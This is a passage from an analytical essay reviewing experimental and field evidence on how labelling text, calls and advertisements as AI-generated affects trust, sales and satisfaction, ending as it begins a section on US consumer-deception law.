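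Evidence is mixed on whether labelling some content as AI-generated changes how people judge unlabelled content. Altay and Gilardi found no significant change in ratings of unlabelled headlines in either of their experiments, including when half of the AI headlines were left unlabelled. In the second experiment, their best estimate was a gain of 0.04 points, with a plausible range from −0.04 to 0.11. The top of that range is as large as the effect of the label itself in that experiment, so they can't rule out a gain that matters. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a study in which labels on AI-generated pictures made people more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures, and less willing to believe true claims illustrated with labelled ones.

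This last result is the worst outcome for a labelling rule justified by accuracy, because the label moved people away from the truth in both directions. Pictures may differ from text, since people often treat a photograph as proof. A shopper might make a similar mistake with the rucksack, trusting a rival's page because it has no AI notice, even though its author copied the weight from the wrong model.

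### A thousand descriptions

Part of what these readers do is reasonable, though, if AI text contains more errors on average. How much less they should trust a labelled page depends on what else the label might have said, and an invented example makes this easier to see. Take 1,000 product descriptions from many shops:

| Who wrote it | Descriptions | Containing an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
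| A person | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| AI, then reviewed by a person | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| AI, with no review | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| All | 1,000 | 26 | 2.6% |

A customer who doesn't know whether a page was written by AI should put the chance that it contains an error at 2.6%. If every AI-written page carries a label, and 18 of those 600 pages contain an error, a customer who sees the label should raise her estimate to 3%, an increase of less than half a percentage point. If a page has no label, she should lower her estimate to 2%.

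If the label on the 300 unreviewed AI pages reads "not reviewed by a person" instead, she should expect an error on 5% of the pages that carry it. The other 700 pages have 11 errors, a rate of 1.6%. A consumer group with time to check 300 pages against the manufacturers' sheets would find about eight errors by choosing pages at random, about nine by choosing from those with an AI label, and all 15 of the errors on the unreviewed pages by choosing those.

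The AI label does badly because it groups the most reliable pages with the least reliable. If the owner has checked every figure on the rucksack page, the page belongs to a group with a 1% error rate, but the label would lead a sensible customer to expect 3%. She would also think a human-written page safer, at 2%, though it is twice as likely to be wrong. Real customers react less sensibly. Altay and Gilardi's readers responded to "generated by AI" about a third as strongly as to a label calling the headline false. A label saying that a page is false should make readers nearly certain of an error, whereas the AI label here raises the chance of one by 0.4 percentage points.

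What readers can infer from an AI label depends on how much AI text people review. If a share *q* of it is reviewed, then with these error rates AI-written pages as a group are wrong 5 − 4*q* per cent of the time. With no review, that is 5%, and the AI label is as informative as the review label. At *q* = 0.75 it is 2%, the same as for human writers, so the AI label doesn't help readers judge accuracy. Above that, the label is weak evidence that a page is more accurate than a human-written one. The argument for the AI label is therefore much stronger if most shops publish AI text unread than if they check it. The error rates could also change, and as models improve, unreviewed AI pages may stop being the least accurate.

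Uneven compliance could upset the result further. Suppose careful shops review and label their AI pages, while careless shops do neither. The labelled pages are now the 300 reviewed ones, with an error rate of 1%. The 700 unlabelled pages contain 23 errors, or 3.3%. A customer who treats the label as a warning will avoid the most reliable pages and trust the rest, which illustrates Webb-Davies's complaint about honest writers.

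No shop would voluntarily label a page "not reviewed by a person", and customers couldn't check whether a shop that omitted the label had really reviewed the page. They couldn't check what a missing AI label meant either. Shops' reluctance to use the "not reviewed" label is partly an advantage, since they could avoid it by having somebody read the page. The label would need a strict definition of review, or an owner could skim 3,000 descriptions in an afternoon and count them as reviewed.

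The claim that readers need an AI label to judge accuracy is weak for the two pages, where a statement about review would help readers more. It's stronger for the chat, where the notices "this is an AI" and "no person has reviewed this" would appear on exactly the same replies.

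## Experiments on trust when only the stated author changes

To measure the effect of an AI notice by itself, researchers show everyone the same content and change only what they say about its author. Suppose 200 shoppers read the English rucksack page, and 100 of them, chosen at random, also see the words "written by AI". If the unlabelled group rates the shop's trustworthiness at 5.0 out of 7 and the labelled group at 4.4, the trust penalty is 0.6 points. The notice caused that difference, apart from any chance variation between the groups.

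A tempting shortcut is to compare AI text that carries a label with human text that doesn't, but this mixes two effects. If *R* is the average rating, then

*R*(AI text, labelled) − *R*(human text, unlabelled) = [*R*(AI text, labelled) − *R*(AI text, unlabelled)] + [*R*(AI text, unlabelled) − *R*(human text, unlabelled)]

The left-hand bracket measures the effect of the notice, and the right-hand one measures the effect of the writing. The two effects can have opposite signs, as when readers like an AI's prose but like it less once they learn an AI wrote it. Joos and colleagues found that readers trusted unlabelled AI-altered posts about as much as the originals, and they urge other researchers to distinguish the two effects.

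### Trust in people who say they used AI

In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona report 13 experiments on whether people trust someone less for disclosing that they used AI. Those who disclosed it were trusted less in every experiment. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants, according to the university's own account, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). In *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, an article for the Mexican business school EGADE, Schilke and Reimann write that the tasks included routine emails, job application letters, tax refund estimates and graphic design, and that the people judging included students, legal analysts and hiring managers.

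Ober reports three of the drops in trust. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it. The advertising result is closest to the rucksack shop, though an investor has more to lose from a careless firm than someone buying a bag does.

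In the grading experiment, students also had less trust in a teacher who used AI for marking than in one who used a human teaching assistant, according to Glessmer (2025), an academic who writes about university teaching. This shows that they weren't simply objecting to delegation.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to a loss of legitimacy, the sense that a person is behaving properly for the setting. In the passages Glessmer quotes, they argue that people gain little trust by following the unwritten rules of a job but lose a lot by breaking them. Many people assume that professionals do their own work, so disclosing AI use draws attention to a breach nobody had noticed.

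Schilke and Reimann (2026), in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, examined this explanation further. They asked 130 Americans to imagine that an acquaintance in human resources had started using ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Of these, 54 had no concerns about whether this was socially appropriate. The other 76 wrote that it wasn't common practice, that she was "taking the easy route", or that it seemed insincere. In a separate experiment, 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read the managing director's letter dismissing a colleague. Those who saw that ChatGPT had drafted it rated their trust in the director at 2.38 on average, 15% lower than the 2.81 from those who saw no mention of AI. This difference is close to the earlier figures, although such percentages depend on where a rating scale starts.

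Participants who knew about ChatGPT also thought the director less typical, less committed to the job and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann think the oddness registers first and prompts harder questions about commitment and sincerity. They acknowledge that they measured these impressions without varying them, so the experiment can't establish the order. A dismissal letter is also about as far from a list of pockets as business writing gets, because the person who receives one has every reason to wonder whether the sender gave it any thought. (The article ends with a disclosure that its authors used ChatGPT for their test materials, for coding the written answers and for preliminary copy-editing.)

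Ober reports that trust still fell when people said that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had reviewed its output. But Altay and Gilardi's headline readers no longer rated headlines lower when they were told that AI had played a smaller part. The results most likely differ because headline readers were judging a claim, while Schilke and Reimann's participants were judging a person. A note that staff had checked every figure could therefore help the customer believe the rucksack's weight but still reduce her goodwill toward the shop.

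Fear of errors doesn't fully explain why people lose trust in someone who discloses using AI. In Schilke and Reimann's meta-analysis of their own experiments, the loss of trust was smaller among people who thought AI was accurate, but it didn't disappear. People also trusted someone using AI less than an AI doing the same task alone. If they had worried only about mistakes, adding a responsible human should have increased their trust.

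### The cost of exposure

Trust fell most when someone else revealed a person's use of AI, for instance after running a detector. Suppose a shop would lose *D* in trust by disclosing its use of AI and a larger amount *E* if someone exposed it, and the chance of exposure is *p*. If the shop cares only about its reputation, it does better on average by staying silent whenever *pE* < *D*, or *p* < *D*/*E*. With *D* at 18 points, like the investors' 18%, and an invented 27 points for *E*, silence is better as long as the chance of exposure is below two in three.

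Few shops face a risk of exposure that high. Most customers can't recognise AI text, so exposure would have to come from a dismissed translator or an obvious slip, such as a page that still contains the instructions to the AI. The finding on exposure therefore gives a practical reason for honesty only to firms that are likely to be caught.

Schilke and Reimann think that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can work, but that a mandatory rule needs enforcement, for which they suggest AI detectors. Glessmer calls detectors questionable. An inspector could ask a shop that generated 3,000 descriptions overnight for its system logs, which would be better evidence than a detector's output.

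### Varying the text as well as the notice

Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025), in *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content -- Until They Know It's AI*, paired human answers to popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow, such as what started the Second World War, with answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Llama. Each of 846 participants chose the better answer in up to five pairs, and a randomly selected group could see the source of each answer.

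The title of the study by Parshakov and colleagues overstates its result. Participants chose between human and AI answers, and most chose the AI's whether or not they knew the source. Knowing the source raised the odds of choosing the human answer by about 12%, so if 30 people in 100 had chosen it without knowing, about 32 would have chosen it knowing. The shift appeared mainly among men. The margins of error are doubtful because the researchers calculated them by grouping participants by gender, which gives too few groups for that method to work well. The AI's answers were also longer, which may explain some of the preference for them.

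An earlier experiment suggests that such results may reflect a preference for human work more than a bias against AI. Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *How Do People Regard AI-Created Content?*, compared work by professional writers, by AI alone, and by each editing the other. According to Parshakov and colleagues, people who didn't know the source often rated the AI's work higher. Disclosing the source narrowed the gap, mostly because people rated work more highly when they knew it came from a human expert. Learning that AI was involved made little difference.

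Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, found something similar with summaries of research papers. Their 69 participants knew machine learning well, and most had doctorates. Each paper had three summaries: one by the paper's authors, one an AI rewrote from the authors' version, and one the AI wrote from the full paper. Akpinar and colleagues told about half the participants how each summary was written and asked the rest to guess. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "The abstract is trustworthy" from −2 to 2.

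| Summary | Average trust, authorship hidden | Average trust, authorship shown |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the authors | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Authors' version rewritten by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |

None of the three kinds of summary lost trust when readers learned who wrote it. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that transparency may raise trust, even in fully AI-written summaries. The table supports this for the two kinds that involved a person, which gained 0.40 and 0.55 points. The fully AI-written summaries gained only 0.03 and went from the most trusted of the three to the least. With so few readers, some of this may be noise, but it fits Zhang and Gosline's premium.

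The readers who had to guess were looking for AI because the researchers had prompted them to. This made them more like the people Zhu and Molnar had told that an email might be AI-written than like ordinary customers. In their comments, the guessers looked for clues in odd phrases and grammar, whereas the informed readers asked whether a summary was clear and gave enough numbers. A label can therefore help suspicious readers by ending the guesswork, but it offers less to shoppers who had no suspicions.

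Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, kept the text the same and varied how much of it they said AI had written. They had an AI write 18 Japanese texts, from an encyclopedia entry to a letter to a friend in hospital. Each of 261 people read four of them and rated the supposed author. The researchers then told them that AI had written some percentage of the text, from 0% to 100%, highlighted the sentences attributed to AI, and asked them to rate the author again. The percentages were invented, since AI had written everything apart from minor corrections.

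The higher the stated percentage, the more the ratings fell for trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability. Letters between friends lost more trust than descriptive texts did. People rated the same author twice, with a revelation in between, which invites them to change their answer, so the drops are probably larger than they would be outside a laboratory. The reasons people gave are more useful. The descriptive texts were an encyclopedia entry, a news report and an equipment tutorial. Of 155 comments on them, 39 said that the author now seemed less credible or expert, and only 7 complained of lost warmth. One reader said it was unclear whether the author had verified the information. A customer reading the rucksack page might have the same doubt, which the shop can address, unlike a loss of warmth.

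### A result with no penalty

Li and Yang (2024), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, showed 800 people in China four short items about health, one true and one false news item and one true and one false advertisement. Half of the participants saw the items with a yellow warning sign and the words "Content generated by AI". Overall, the label didn't significantly change how accurate or credible people thought the items were, or how willing they were to share them, but it slightly increased their willingness to share the false ones.

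Because it used advertisements, this experiment is one of the closest to a shop's page, and its sample was large enough to detect a moderate penalty. But each participant saw labels on everything or on nothing, so the replicant effect could not appear. Li and Yang also recruited the whole labelled group before the unlabelled one, so participants weren't randomly assigned. Their result shows that a label needn't do harm where everything carries one. It doesn't contradict the penalties that other researchers found when people judged a single author against their usual expectations.

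### Who minds, and whether the penalty is shrinking

People's opinion of AI affects the trust penalty more reliably than their use of it. Schilke and Reimann found the penalty weaker among people who like technology. *Transparency Without Trust*, from the Nuremberg market research institute NIM, reports the same pattern for labelled advertisements. Nakano and colleagues found that participants who felt more able to use and recognise AI were more forgiving. However, Schilke and Reimann found that frequent use alone did not reduce the penalty, which casts doubt on the expectation that it will disappear as more people use AI.

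The longest series of experiments concerns creative writing. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes 16 experiments in which Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans had 27,491 participants read poems and stories with different statements about the author. Participants rated the writing lower when they were told that AI was involved. To reduce this penalty, the researchers changed the style and the characters, asked people to judge only qualities such as logic and coherence, praised the AI's abilities beforehand, gave it a name and a gender, and described it as a tool in a writer's hands. None of these changes reliably reduced the penalty, which lasted through about two years of data collection that began in early 2023. Readers also gave lower ratings to prize-winning stories by human writers when they believed that AI had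 been involved.

Stories may be an extreme case, since perceived authenticity best explained their lower ratings, and readers don't judge a weight in kilograms by its authenticity. But Dibia cites work from before the current language models in which readers also preferred news articles described as human-written to identical ones described as computer-written.

Schilke and Reimann give a reason to expect the trust penalty to decline. If it begins with a feeling that using AI is unusual, it should weaken as AI use becomes routine, even among people who would still object on reflection. This is still a prediction, since Raj's data end around early 2025 and Li and Yang's come from April 2024, so neither can show how people react now. The cleanest test would be to repeat one of the early experiments word for word.

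### What a penalty proves

People who think disclosure is owed can argue from these results. Trusting someone means being willing to depend on them. If customers would depend less on the shop after learning that it used AI, then those who don't know depend on it more than they would choose to. The shop profits from this and could correct it with one line of text, so its silence looks much like the grain merchant's silence, which Cicero condemned.

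Others think the same results show prejudice. Parshakov and colleagues describe their result as a bias against AI-generated content, and Webb-Davies makes a similar complaint on behalf of writers. Both groups in these experiments read the same text, so the text can't justify the lower rating. Reacting to a fact doesn't by itself entitle people to know it, just as a biased employer isn't entitled to photographs of job applicants.

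The comparison with job applications is a good answer to the claim that any penalty proves a duty to disclose. But the prejudice argument overlooks that identical words can be different evidence about whoever sent them. An employer reads a cover letter partly to find out whether the applicant can write, and an equally polished letter written by an AI tells the employer less about that. It isn't prejudice to mark the applicant down for this reason, though it would be to mark down the letter itself. Any penalty should be judged by whether authorship is relevant to what people are marking down.

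Some findings support the view that people have good reason to care whether AI wrote a text. Nakano and colleagues found the largest loss of trust in letters to friends, where readers rely most on the writer's sincerity. Akpinar and colleagues cite work by Rae in which an AI label didn't change trust in the quality of a text but made its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working, a distinction a fair-minded reader would draw. When Akpinar and colleagues grouped their 69 participants by attitude, the group that most favoured disclosure, 27 people, thought AI was well suited to academic work, while those sceptical of AI favoured disclosure less. So people can want to know about AI use without thinking less of those who use it, and finding no loss of trust wouldn't show that readers weren't owed the information.

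Other findings look more like prejudice. One of Nakano's participants said the AI's editing had made the highlighted sentences shorter, and another noticed more technical terms in the AI's parts. The researchers had highlighted sentences at random in texts written entirely by AI, so the differences came from the readers' expectations. Raj's results with prize-winning stories also suggest prejudice. So does the failure of the human-review wording, since people worried about carelessness should be reassured that a person checked the work. However, participants may not have believed that claim, and customers would have some reason to doubt a shop that made it.

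Schilke and Reimann found what they call a form of hypocrisy, in which people fault others for using AI while using it themselves. This is weak evidence of prejudice, because people who tell white lies still mind hearing them. The greater loss of trust when a third party exposes AI use suggests that people resent the secrecy as well as the AI, which would favour disclosure. But they may distrust anyone whom a third party has exposed, whatever the secret. An experimenter could check by revealing that a freelance copywriter had written the shop's pages. If that reduced trust in the shop as much, the finding would have little to do with AI.

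A better test of the dispute would use Tarsney's standard, which asks what people would believe if they had all the relevant information and time to think. Researchers could show the bag on a scale to the shoppers who marked down the rucksack page, explain what the AI did and what the staff checked, and ask whether they stand by their ratings. Many withdrawals would support the charge of prejudice, while few would support the claim that shoppers had a reason to care. The answers would probably depend on what they had objected to. Few shoppers would still doubt the weight after seeing the bag on the scale, but someone who had marked the shop down for replacing its translator would have no reason to change her mind.

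## Evidence from sales, customer service and translation

Most participants in the trust experiments rated an imagined person or a text they had no use for. A shopper who thinks slightly less of a shop may still buy a rucksack there. To learn how a disclosure notice affects behaviour, researchers need a firm that will randomly vary what its real customers see or hear and count who buys. Few firms have agreed, and those that have mostly wanted to know about sales and clicks, so there is more evidence on what disclosure costs the firm than on whether customers were glad to be told.

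### Sales calls and customer service

The best-known field experiment, by Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), predates today's language models. It randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a tightly structured sales call from either a human worker or a chatbot. When the chatbot didn't identify itself as a chatbot, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it did so before the conversation began, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7%.

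The offer was equally good either way, but customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and ended their calls early, so they heard less of it. They also thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Luo and colleagues attribute this to a bias against machines, since the chatbot was objectively competent. They seem right about knowledge, but their explanation is less convincing for empathy, because a good sales record doesn't show that the seller cared about the customer.

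The loss was smaller when the chatbot disclosed itself later in the call, and among customers with more experience of AI. Late disclosure appeals to a firm because the customer has already given the call her attention, and she might resent it for the same reason. If the disclosure comes before she commits herself, she can still back out. But it would not help a customer who spent half an hour explaining a late payment to "Jane" and wouldn't have done so had she known Jane was a chatbot.

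Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, ran a similar test on YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches lorry drivers with loads. A voice chatbot phoned 11,000 drivers to ask whether they could take a particular load. It introduced itself to some as "an AI customer service" and to the others only as "the dispatcher". A driver who hears that the dispatcher is calling will picture a person, so the undisclosed calls were closer to paltering than to omitting a byline.

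The platform also gave some versions of the chatbot humanlike speech habits, such as "mm-hmm" and "that, uh". The table gives approximate shares for a driver with the model's baseline characteristics, based on the estimates in Xu and colleagues' appendix.

| Chatbot | Drivers who responded | Drivers interested in the load |
|---|---|---|
| Plain speech, undisclosed | 85% | 35% |
| Plain speech, disclosed | 74% | 36% |
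| Humanlike speech, undisclosed | 92% | 49% |
| Humanlike speech, disclosed | 87% | 50% |

Disclosure lowered the response rate by 11 percentage points for the plain chatbot and by about half that for the humanlike one. It didn't noticeably reduce the share of drivers interested in the load for either chatbot. Both columns cover the same calls, so the drivers put off by the word "AI" may mostly have been ones who would have turned the load down anyway. Humanlike speech is also easier to defend when the chatbot says it is an AI. A driver who has just heard this is unlikely to take an "uh" as proof that the caller is human, whereas for a driver who hasn't, it strengthens a false belief.

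Both experiments have the same limits as evidence about the rucksack shop. The firm called people who hadn't asked to be called and could hang up without losing anything, whereas a customer at a returns desk wants something from the shop. The technology was also old. Xu and colleagues published in 2026, but the platform had adopted the humanlike speech by December 2022, so the test calls were made before then.

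*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised experiments on customers who made contact themselves, run in 2023 and 2024 on one of the world's largest cross-border shopping platforms. In one, 44,614 customers asked a question before buying. Some received an automatic message that no customer service was available, and the rest could talk to an AI chatbot. Those offered the chatbot spent 16.3% more. No service is a weak comparison, but a further trial compared the chatbot with human agents and found no significant difference in spending. When the chatbot passed the questions it couldn't resolve to human agents, customers spent 11.5% more than those served only by humans, though this result is only marginally significant.

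The platform didn't vary whether customers knew they were talking to an AI, so these figures don't measure the effect of a notice. They do suggest that an honest notice could describe a service worth having, because the shop could describe the arrangement that did best by writing "This is an AI. It can't accept late returns, but our staff can". Nobody outside the platform can check how accurate the chatbot's answers were, because the platform withheld the transcripts. One of the five researchers also worked for the platform during the project, and two were consultants to it.

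### Product text and advertisements

The same platform tested AI-written product descriptions on about 4.8 million customers in December 2023. Nearly half of the products it sold itself had little or no text, because their Chinese suppliers put most product information in pictures. For about 45,000 products, a random half of the customers saw an AI-written description above any existing text. Those customers spent 2.1% more and returned 3.9% fewer of their orders. In the English-language part of the test, sales rose by 6.5% for products that started with fewer than 50 words of text and didn't change significantly for the rest.

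The fall in returns is some evidence that the descriptions were accurate, since customers tend to return a bag that doesn't match its description. But the test compared more text with less, so it doesn't show that an AI writes better than a copywriter. It also didn't test the effect of labeling the text as AI-written. Fang, Yuan and colleagues think that in most of the experiments the AI worked in the background, where few customers would have noticed it.

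If AI descriptions raise sales by 2.1%, a label that put off one buyer in fifty would roughly cancel the gain. A shop therefore has a commercial reason not to disclose its use of AI, even if it expects the trust penalty to be tiny. A shop whose pages were already detailed would have no sales gain to offset that penalty.

The closest thing to a test of the label is an experiment on an Asian car-sales platform. According to the slides for *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, it involved 152,634 people over nine months from November 2024. They saw summaries of reviews that had no stated source, were labelled as AI-generated, or were credited to a human editor. The researchers set out to measure effects on dealer appointments and purchases, and the title suggests that the AI label backfired. The cars cost about $62,000 on average, so buyers had good reason to notice who had written the summaries.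 Readers also rely on the author of a review summary to choose fairly among the reviews, which matters less for a list of product features. Some of the summaries in the experiment gave only the positive points.

The effects of disclosure are clearer in advertising, though mostly for pictures. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* (2025) introduces a study by Hyesoo Lee, Anindya Ghose and two colleagues at Emory University, which compared visual advertisements by human experts with AI-modified versions and with advertisements created entirely by AI. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports that the click-through rate in the field test fell by about 31.5% when the advertisement disclosed AI involvement. The abstract on the consultancy Compass Lexecon's website (2025) gives the drop as "up to 31.5%", so this is the largest drop, not a typical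 one. If the baseline was the human experts' work rather than the same advertisements without the notice, the figure also includes differences between the pictures.

Customers also react to AI that nobody has disclosed. In *AI in disguise*, Exner, Hartmann and colleagues analysed more than 16 billion showings of display advertisements by over seven thousand advertisers. Advertisements with AI-generated images had a higher click rate than those with human-made images, but only when the AI-generated images didn't look like AI. This wasn't a randomised experiment, and images that look like AI may just be worse images. But if the look itself puts people off, it works like a label the advertiser didn't choose to attach. Text gives readers fewer such clues, so a shop can hide the use of AI more easily in a product description than in a photograph.

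*LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) had participants choose between an AI advertisement and a human one. People who correctly identified the AI's advertisement were 21.2% less likely to prefer it, yet 50.3% of them still did. The study did not control who noticed, so the drop may partly reflect clumsier advertisements, which are easier to spot and also less appealing. People aged 18 to 24 identified the AI's work 73% of the time, while those over 65 did no better than guessing, at 48.3%. A label would therefore mainly benefit older customers, since many younger ones would already have recognised the AI's work.

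The evidence on advertising copy comes from the laboratory. According to Akpinar and colleagues, Zhang and Gosline's comparison of human and AI work included advertisements. The human label accounted for most of the effect in that experiment, so a shop that labels its AI text may lose less from that label than from a rival who advertises "written by people".

A field test in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) suggests that the wording of an advertisement may have little effect on its performance. People working with AI produced better text, which raised the click-through rate by about 1%, but their advertisements as a whole performed no differently from the others. Nobody told the audience that AI had been used.

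### Translation

Translation has the weakest evidence on disclosure, although there is good evidence that people benefit from AI translation. Customers on the cross-border platform who didn't speak English were often served by English-speaking agents in the Philippines. In an October 2023 test of about 200,000 of these customers, AI translated both sides of the conversation for some of them. The platform's own analysts put the increase in satisfaction at 5.2% and gave no margin of error. The other customers had to manage in English, so the test compared AI translation with no translation. A human translator would have been a tougher comparison, but native-language agents cost the platform about three times as much.

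In this exchange, the customer relies on the agent to solve her problem and on the AI only to translate. If the translation is accurate, she loses little by not knowing that an AI produced it. A notice would still help her when an answer seemed odd, because she could ask the agent to rephrase it instead of concluding that the agent was rude or confused.

Readers of a novel rely on much more than accuracy. *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) compared two English translations of the openings of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels. One was the published translation by a professional, and the other came from a system in which current AI models drafted, criticised and revised each other's work. Each excerpt was about 8,000 words, or 30 pages. The study paid 15 keen readers, and two of them read both versions of each excerpt without knowing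 which was which.

After reading both versions in full, readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons, a result that could easily be chance. They then compared the same texts side by side in passages of about 300 words and preferred the human version in 522 of 772 cases, about two-thirds, which is too large a margin to be chance. They also rated the human translations higher for smoothness and fitness to publish. One reader praised a human version for "having soul", and another described an AI version as "translation for dummies". The AI's quality varied more within a single book than the human translators' did.

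So the two versions weren't equally good, at least in these readers' judgment, and a publisher who chose the AI's would be selling a somewhat worse book. Automatic measures of translation quality, including AI models acting as judges, all scored the AI's version higher. A publisher who relied on them would be wrongly reassured that an AI translation was as good as a professional's.

Readers couldn't reliably tell the human version from the AI one, and guessed correctly 17 times out of 30. Some used dashes as a clue, and others assumed that an AI wouldn't swear. They still tended to prefer the version they believed to be human.

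That finding has two possible explanations. Readers may decide which version they like and then credit it to a human, or they may guess which is human and then like it better. If the guess comes first, a label would change how much they enjoyed the text. If the liking comes first, a label would surprise them, and some might change their minds out of embarrassment. The experiment can't separate the two because nobody saw a label. To do so, researchers would have to vary only the label on a translation, and test a set of instructions as well as a novel. If the label made readers like the novel much less but didn't affect the instructions, that would support the reliance view. An equal drop for both would suggest a general dislike of AI.

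### Doctors' replies to patients

Doctors' messages to patients need to be both accurate and personal, and they carry higher stakes than messages from a shop. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in late 2023. Each read imaginary exchanges about a repeat prescription, a side effect or a scan that might show cancer. Doctors wrote half of the replies, and ChatGPT wrote the rest, which doctors checked for accuracy and hardly changed. Regardless of who wrote it, each reply came with a statement that the doctor had written it, a statement that AI had written it, or no statement.

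The design varies the text and the notice separately, which few studies in shops have done. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the AI's replies 0.30 points higher than human-written ones for satisfaction and 0.43 higher for making them feel cared for. The AI's replies were equally accurate but tended to be longer and more detailed. An AI notice lowered satisfaction by 0.09 points compared with no notice, and by 0.13 compared with a statement that the doctor had written the reply.

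Cavalier and colleagues found no sign that the notice affected AI replies and doctors' replies differently, so the effects can be added. An AI reply with an honest notice should score about 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 points above a doctor's reply with no notice. A clinic that used AI openly could therefore leave its patients more satisfied than one that didn't use it. Cavalier and colleagues recommend disclosure partly because it lowers satisfaction so little. They also argue that patients have a right to know the source of information about their care, and that doctors shouldn't hide it because doing so would add to the advantage they already have over patients.

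More surprisingly, the notice had no greater effect for the message about possible cancer than for the one about a prescription. On the reliance view, the effect should have been greater for the cancer message, because a frightened patient cares more about whether a doctor has thought about her. The use of vignettes may explain the result, since nobody in the survey was actually waiting for a scan. Respondents were also older and better educated than the committee as a whole, and the sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

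A third of the patients who ranked five possible notices put this one first: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". The health system is adopting it. When the AI drafted a message and the doctor barely changed it, this wording reverses their roles. Patients may have liked it because it reassured them that their doctor was the author, which is the belief that the disclosure was supposed to correct. "Dr. T. checked this message, which AI drafted" would be more accurate in those cases and almost as short.

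In practice, doctors may do more than check AI drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, most of which used simulated or anonymised messages. In the few live pilots, clinicians made little use of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them. If they rewrite a draft thoroughly, "with the support of automated tools" is a fair description.

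High satisfaction isn't evidence that medical advice is good. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, participants were more satisfied with the AI's answers than with the clinicians'. Among the AI's answers, participants were most satisfied with those on cardiology, while clinicians rated those on endocrinology highest for information quality and empathy. The participants weren't the patients who had asked the questions. A patient who can't judge an answer has good reason to want to know whether a doctor has read it.

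### How the settings compare

A fall of 80% in purchases and a fall of three points in patients' satisfaction look as though they come from different worlds. Part of the gap is arithmetic. Suppose that people's inclination to do something follows a bell curve, and that a person does it if their inclination is above a certain threshold. If a notice lowers everyone's inclination by the same small amount, it removes a large share of the buyers when buying is rare, because most buyers were only just over the threshold. When nearly everyone says yes, it removes few. To compare studies, one can calculate how far the notice must have moved the whole curve, in standard deviations:

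shift = Φ⁻¹(share without the notice) − Φ⁻¹(share with the notice)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Two starting shares in the table are assumptions. The share for the advertisements is the average click rate in the data of Exner and colleagues (116 million clicks from 16 billion showings), and the share for the sales calls is a guess of 5%.

| What people did | Without the notice | With the notice | Shift |
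|---|---|---|---|
| Patients satisfied with a reply | 81% | 78% | 0.11 |
| Viewers clicking on an advertisement | 0.73% | 0.50% | 0.13 |
| Drivers responding to a call | 85% | 74% | 0.40 |
| Customers buying during a sales call | 5% | 1% | 0.68 |

The 31.5% drop in clicks and the three-point drop in satisfaction reflect shifts of about the same size. The shift on the telephone was three to six times as large. The starting rate for sales calls is a guess, but any rate between 2% and 20% gives a shift between 0.6 and 0.9.

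This is roughly what the reliance view predicts, because people have most reason to care who is speaking when they are in a conversation. But customers may also have reacted this way because they hadn't asked for the calls, could easily hang up, and in 2019 often had good reason to expect a chatbot to be frustrating. Like the trust penalty in laboratory studies, these losses don't settle whether customers were owed the notice. It is unknown whether customers would react the same way to a better chatbot on a returns desk. *Justification for AI Use* (2025), a trial registered late that year by researchers at the University of Cologne, may help with the wording of disclosures. It varies how an AI voice agent introduces itself in a firm's ordinary outgoing service calls. *How to Disclose?* (2026) likewise varies the wording of disclosures adapted from real Kickstarter projects, but every participant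 sees some disclosure, so its experiments can't compare disclosure with no disclosure.

None of these studies put an AI label on a translation or a plain list of a product's features. The closest evidence comes from pictures and review summaries, where readers have more reason to care who the author is.

A small shop has too few visitors to reliably detect a small loss of sales by testing its own label. About 4% of the customers in the product-description experiment bought something. At that rate, a shop would need about 960,000 visitors who saw the label and as many who didn't to have a good chance of detecting a loss of one buyer in fifty. Only the largest platforms have that many visitors, and they would have little reason to publish a loss if they found one.

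## American consumer-deception law and AI authorship

American consumer law treats a fact as important if knowing it would change what customers do. If a shop doesn't disclose its use of AI because it expects disclosure to reduce sales, that expectation is some evidence that the fact is important, but it doesn't by itself make the silence illegal.

If the rucksack shop also sells to Americans, no general federal statute requires it to disclose AI authorship. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the most important federal rule here, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. In a letter to a congressional committee, the FTC (1983) said it finds deception when a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do.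 The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone was misled.

### Statements and omissions likely to mislead

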